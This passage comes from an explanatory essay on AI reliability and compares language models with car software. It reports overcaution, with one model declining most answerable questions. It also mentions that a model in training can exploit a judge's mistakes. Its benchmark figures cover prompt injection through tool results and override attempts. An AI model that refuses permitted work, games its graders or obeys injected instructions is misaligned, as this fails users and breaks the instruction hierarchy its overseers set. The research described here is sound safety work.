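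A language model trained only to maximise the score would give everyone detailed answers. It would choose instead of blending, as the first lesson recommends, but the 40% who prefer short answers would never get them. The lesson carries over only partly, because a car has to pass on one side, while a chatbot can answer different people differently. To do that, the chatbot needs data on who prefers what, so *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each person's judgements separately.

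### Deciding in advance whose instruction counts

A chatbot can receive instructions from the company that trained it, the developer of an app, the user, and text it retrieves with a tool, such as a web page. OpenAI's models are supposed to rank them in that order. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule using a set of acceptable responses, which starts with every possible response and shrinks as each source in turn adds its instructions. If an instruction would leave the set empty, the model ignores that instruction.

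Suppose a developer requires answers in Spanish and the user asks for no more than 50 words. A short answer in Spanish satisfies both. If the user also asks for English, the model should ignore that request but keep to the length limit. Ignoring only the conflicting request is better than simply ranking modules, which in Kaminka's robot example missed the headings that both modules allowed.

Software in a car can enforce the order of priority in every cycle, but a language model only learns to follow such an order and may fail. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. On average, the models followed the system's instructions in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but resisted instructions hidden in tool results in only 69.6%. They succeeded in over 96% of comparable tasks without a conflict, so most of the failures came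 from the conflict itself.

Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and some models were good at only one of the two tasks. Grok 4.20 kept to the system's instructions in 92.7% of conflicts with users but resisted tool results in only 61.2% of conflicts with them. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test with tool results. A detailed warning about untrusted content raised the average on those tests from 63.4% to 76.2%.

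Newer models appear much more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranked instructions and 99.79% of malicious instructions in third-party content. OpenAI ran these tests itself and trains the model against similar automated attacks, so the figures may not hold for unfamiliar attacks.

Language models have more trouble when instructions have many levels of priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) numbers each instruction and tells the model to follow the one with the lower number, or the later one if they tie. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of ten models solved 42.7% of 853 such tasks, which had up to 12 levels. GPT-5.4 solved 39.5%, although it had scored above 99% on tests with two levels. Accuracy also fell by about eight points when the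 experimenters wrote the same order with a different kind of number. Ordinary sorting software wouldn't make that mistake, so developers could use it to rank the instructions and use the model only to recognise which ones conflict.

Teaching a model to respect priorities can make it worse in other ways. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on artificial conflicts, which raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. But the share of conversations in which it beat an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

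### How often models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, much as Knight and Leveson's student programs did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

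This matters for developers who use models as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses. The leading models in the second row are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

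| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Adding more judges like the three leading models would hardly help. The formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth less than 1.8 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures how much evidence the judges provide about error rates and doesn't predict how accurate their vote will be.

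*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones because their errors were correlated. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Shared errors also limit what a vote can achieve, though the evidence is sometimes overstated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%, a gap that comes partly from counting weak models equally. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, and about ten points better than the average model, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, although the study concludes that voting doesn't help.

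The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answers. This inference is weak, because at least one of fifteen models would be right 98.7% of the time if they all guessed at random among four options.

Voting works much better when the sources that are wrong give different answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, where an answer can be almost any number, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 14.3% of the time.

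Liu's formula separates two causes of such false agreement, which are models erring on the same questions and models choosing the same wrong answer. If four models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.16% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 7%. At that correlation, if each model that errs has a 90% chance of picking the same tempting wrong answer, the vote is unanimous and wrong on 4.6% of questions. If that chance is only 20%, the rate falls to about 1 question in 9,000. Developers should therefore measure how often their models make the same mistake on the kind of question they will face, since a low rate in mathematics doesn't carry over to medicine or law.

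### Having a different component check the answer

Models are poor at judging their own answers. In another experiment, Liu had the model Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then tested several methods for selecting a correct one.

| Method of selection | 30 competition mathematics problems | 198 graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 36.7% | 33.3% |
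| The model scores its own answers | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Agreement among four different models | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Best possible selection | 56.7% | 53.0% |

Self-scoring was worse than counting the answers. Choosing answers by agreement between different models found a correct answer to every mathematics problem whenever one was available, but achieved little of the possible gain in science. The 20-point gain in mathematics amounts to only six problems out of 30.

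The lesson about using a different component therefore holds, but this checker wasn't simpler. Each of the four models had to solve the whole problem again, whereas a car's checker can test a trajectory without planning one. Kim and colleagues show the risk of using a weaker model as the checker. When they treated one model's answers as correct, it underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. It also overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company.

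A weaker checker can still contribute independent evidence. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the mixed group in the table was 1.8 points less accurate than the three leading models alone. On a second set of 300 pairs about the safety of responses, mixing raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%. The leading models were right only 71% of the time there, so they had a smaller advantage for the small models to dilute.

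Simple checks exist for some requirements. Guo and colleagues used short programs to test whether a response was valid JSON, a standard data format, or revealed a secret PIN. They avoided language models as judges because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. This limited the tasks they could include, since no short program can decide whether a response gives harmful advice. McCauley and colleagues also covered such questions of meaning and needed a language model as a judge in 1,103 of their 2,688 scenarios.

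### What a safe default costs

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of stopping is declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), so it should answer only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. When λ is 0, guessing is always worthwhile.

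*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually declined to answer 154. A model trained without a penalty, which almost never declined, got 33.6% of those 154 right and 65.1% wrong, compared with 88.5% right on the full set. So the cautious model had picked out hard problems. It gave up about 52 correct answers to avoid about 100 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

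Other models decline far too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, some of which had no correct option. GPT-6 Astra declined 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option. If half the questions were answerable, its overall decline rate of 68.6% means it declined about 74% of the unanswerable ones, so it was only slightly more likely to decline when it should have. Still, 54% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 26% to 38% for the seven other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem and declined only 1.1% of all questions.

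Accuracy alone would hide this trade-off, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends reporting both how many questions a model answers and how often those answers are wrong. A good balance on one set of questions may not carry over to another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a component to decide which of a model's answers to release. The component released more answers to general-knowledge questions, with fewer errors, but the study found no evidence that it abstained reliably across datasets.

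A system that asks a person for help stays more useful, but only while someone is free to answer. A backlog of requests like Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut could also occur at a company whose software agents all ask for approval when a shared database fails.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Stopping makes a car safer because it removes the energy that does the damage, but an AI system that declines to answer leaves the user's problem in place. A patient who gets no advice on treatments A and B still has the illness and may choose alone. For an agent that acts on a computer, doing nothing is a good default only before it starts a task. If it stops halfway through moving a customer's records, both the old and the new system may be unusable.

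Safety is also harder to define for text. In the running example, a few lines of code can test whether a plan keeps the car far enough from the obstacle. A checker can't measure the safety of medical advice so simply, because two competent doctors may disagree about whether an answer is safe. That disagreement also makes it hard for testers to count the checker's errors.

A language model usually has more time than a car, because a one-minute delay rarely makes a written answer useless. When answering a medical question, the model can use that time to look for a newer guideline or ask which other medicines the patient takes. It therefore has less need for tie-breaking rules and hysteresis, although an agent that trades shares or defends a network also has deadlines.

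The largest difference is that a system that answers in text can describe a disagreement between its sources, while a car has to choose one steering angle. For example, an answer can explain that one guideline recommends A, another recommends B, and patients shouldn't combine them. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures whether models report such disagreements. It looks for confident claims that some of the supplied documents support and others contradict.

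Reporting both sides can be a mistake when only one has good evidence. If treatment B appears only on the website of a company that sells it, an even-handed summary makes the case for B look stronger than it is. If a hospital lets software order the medicine, the software has to choose between A and B, so describing the disagreement is not enough.
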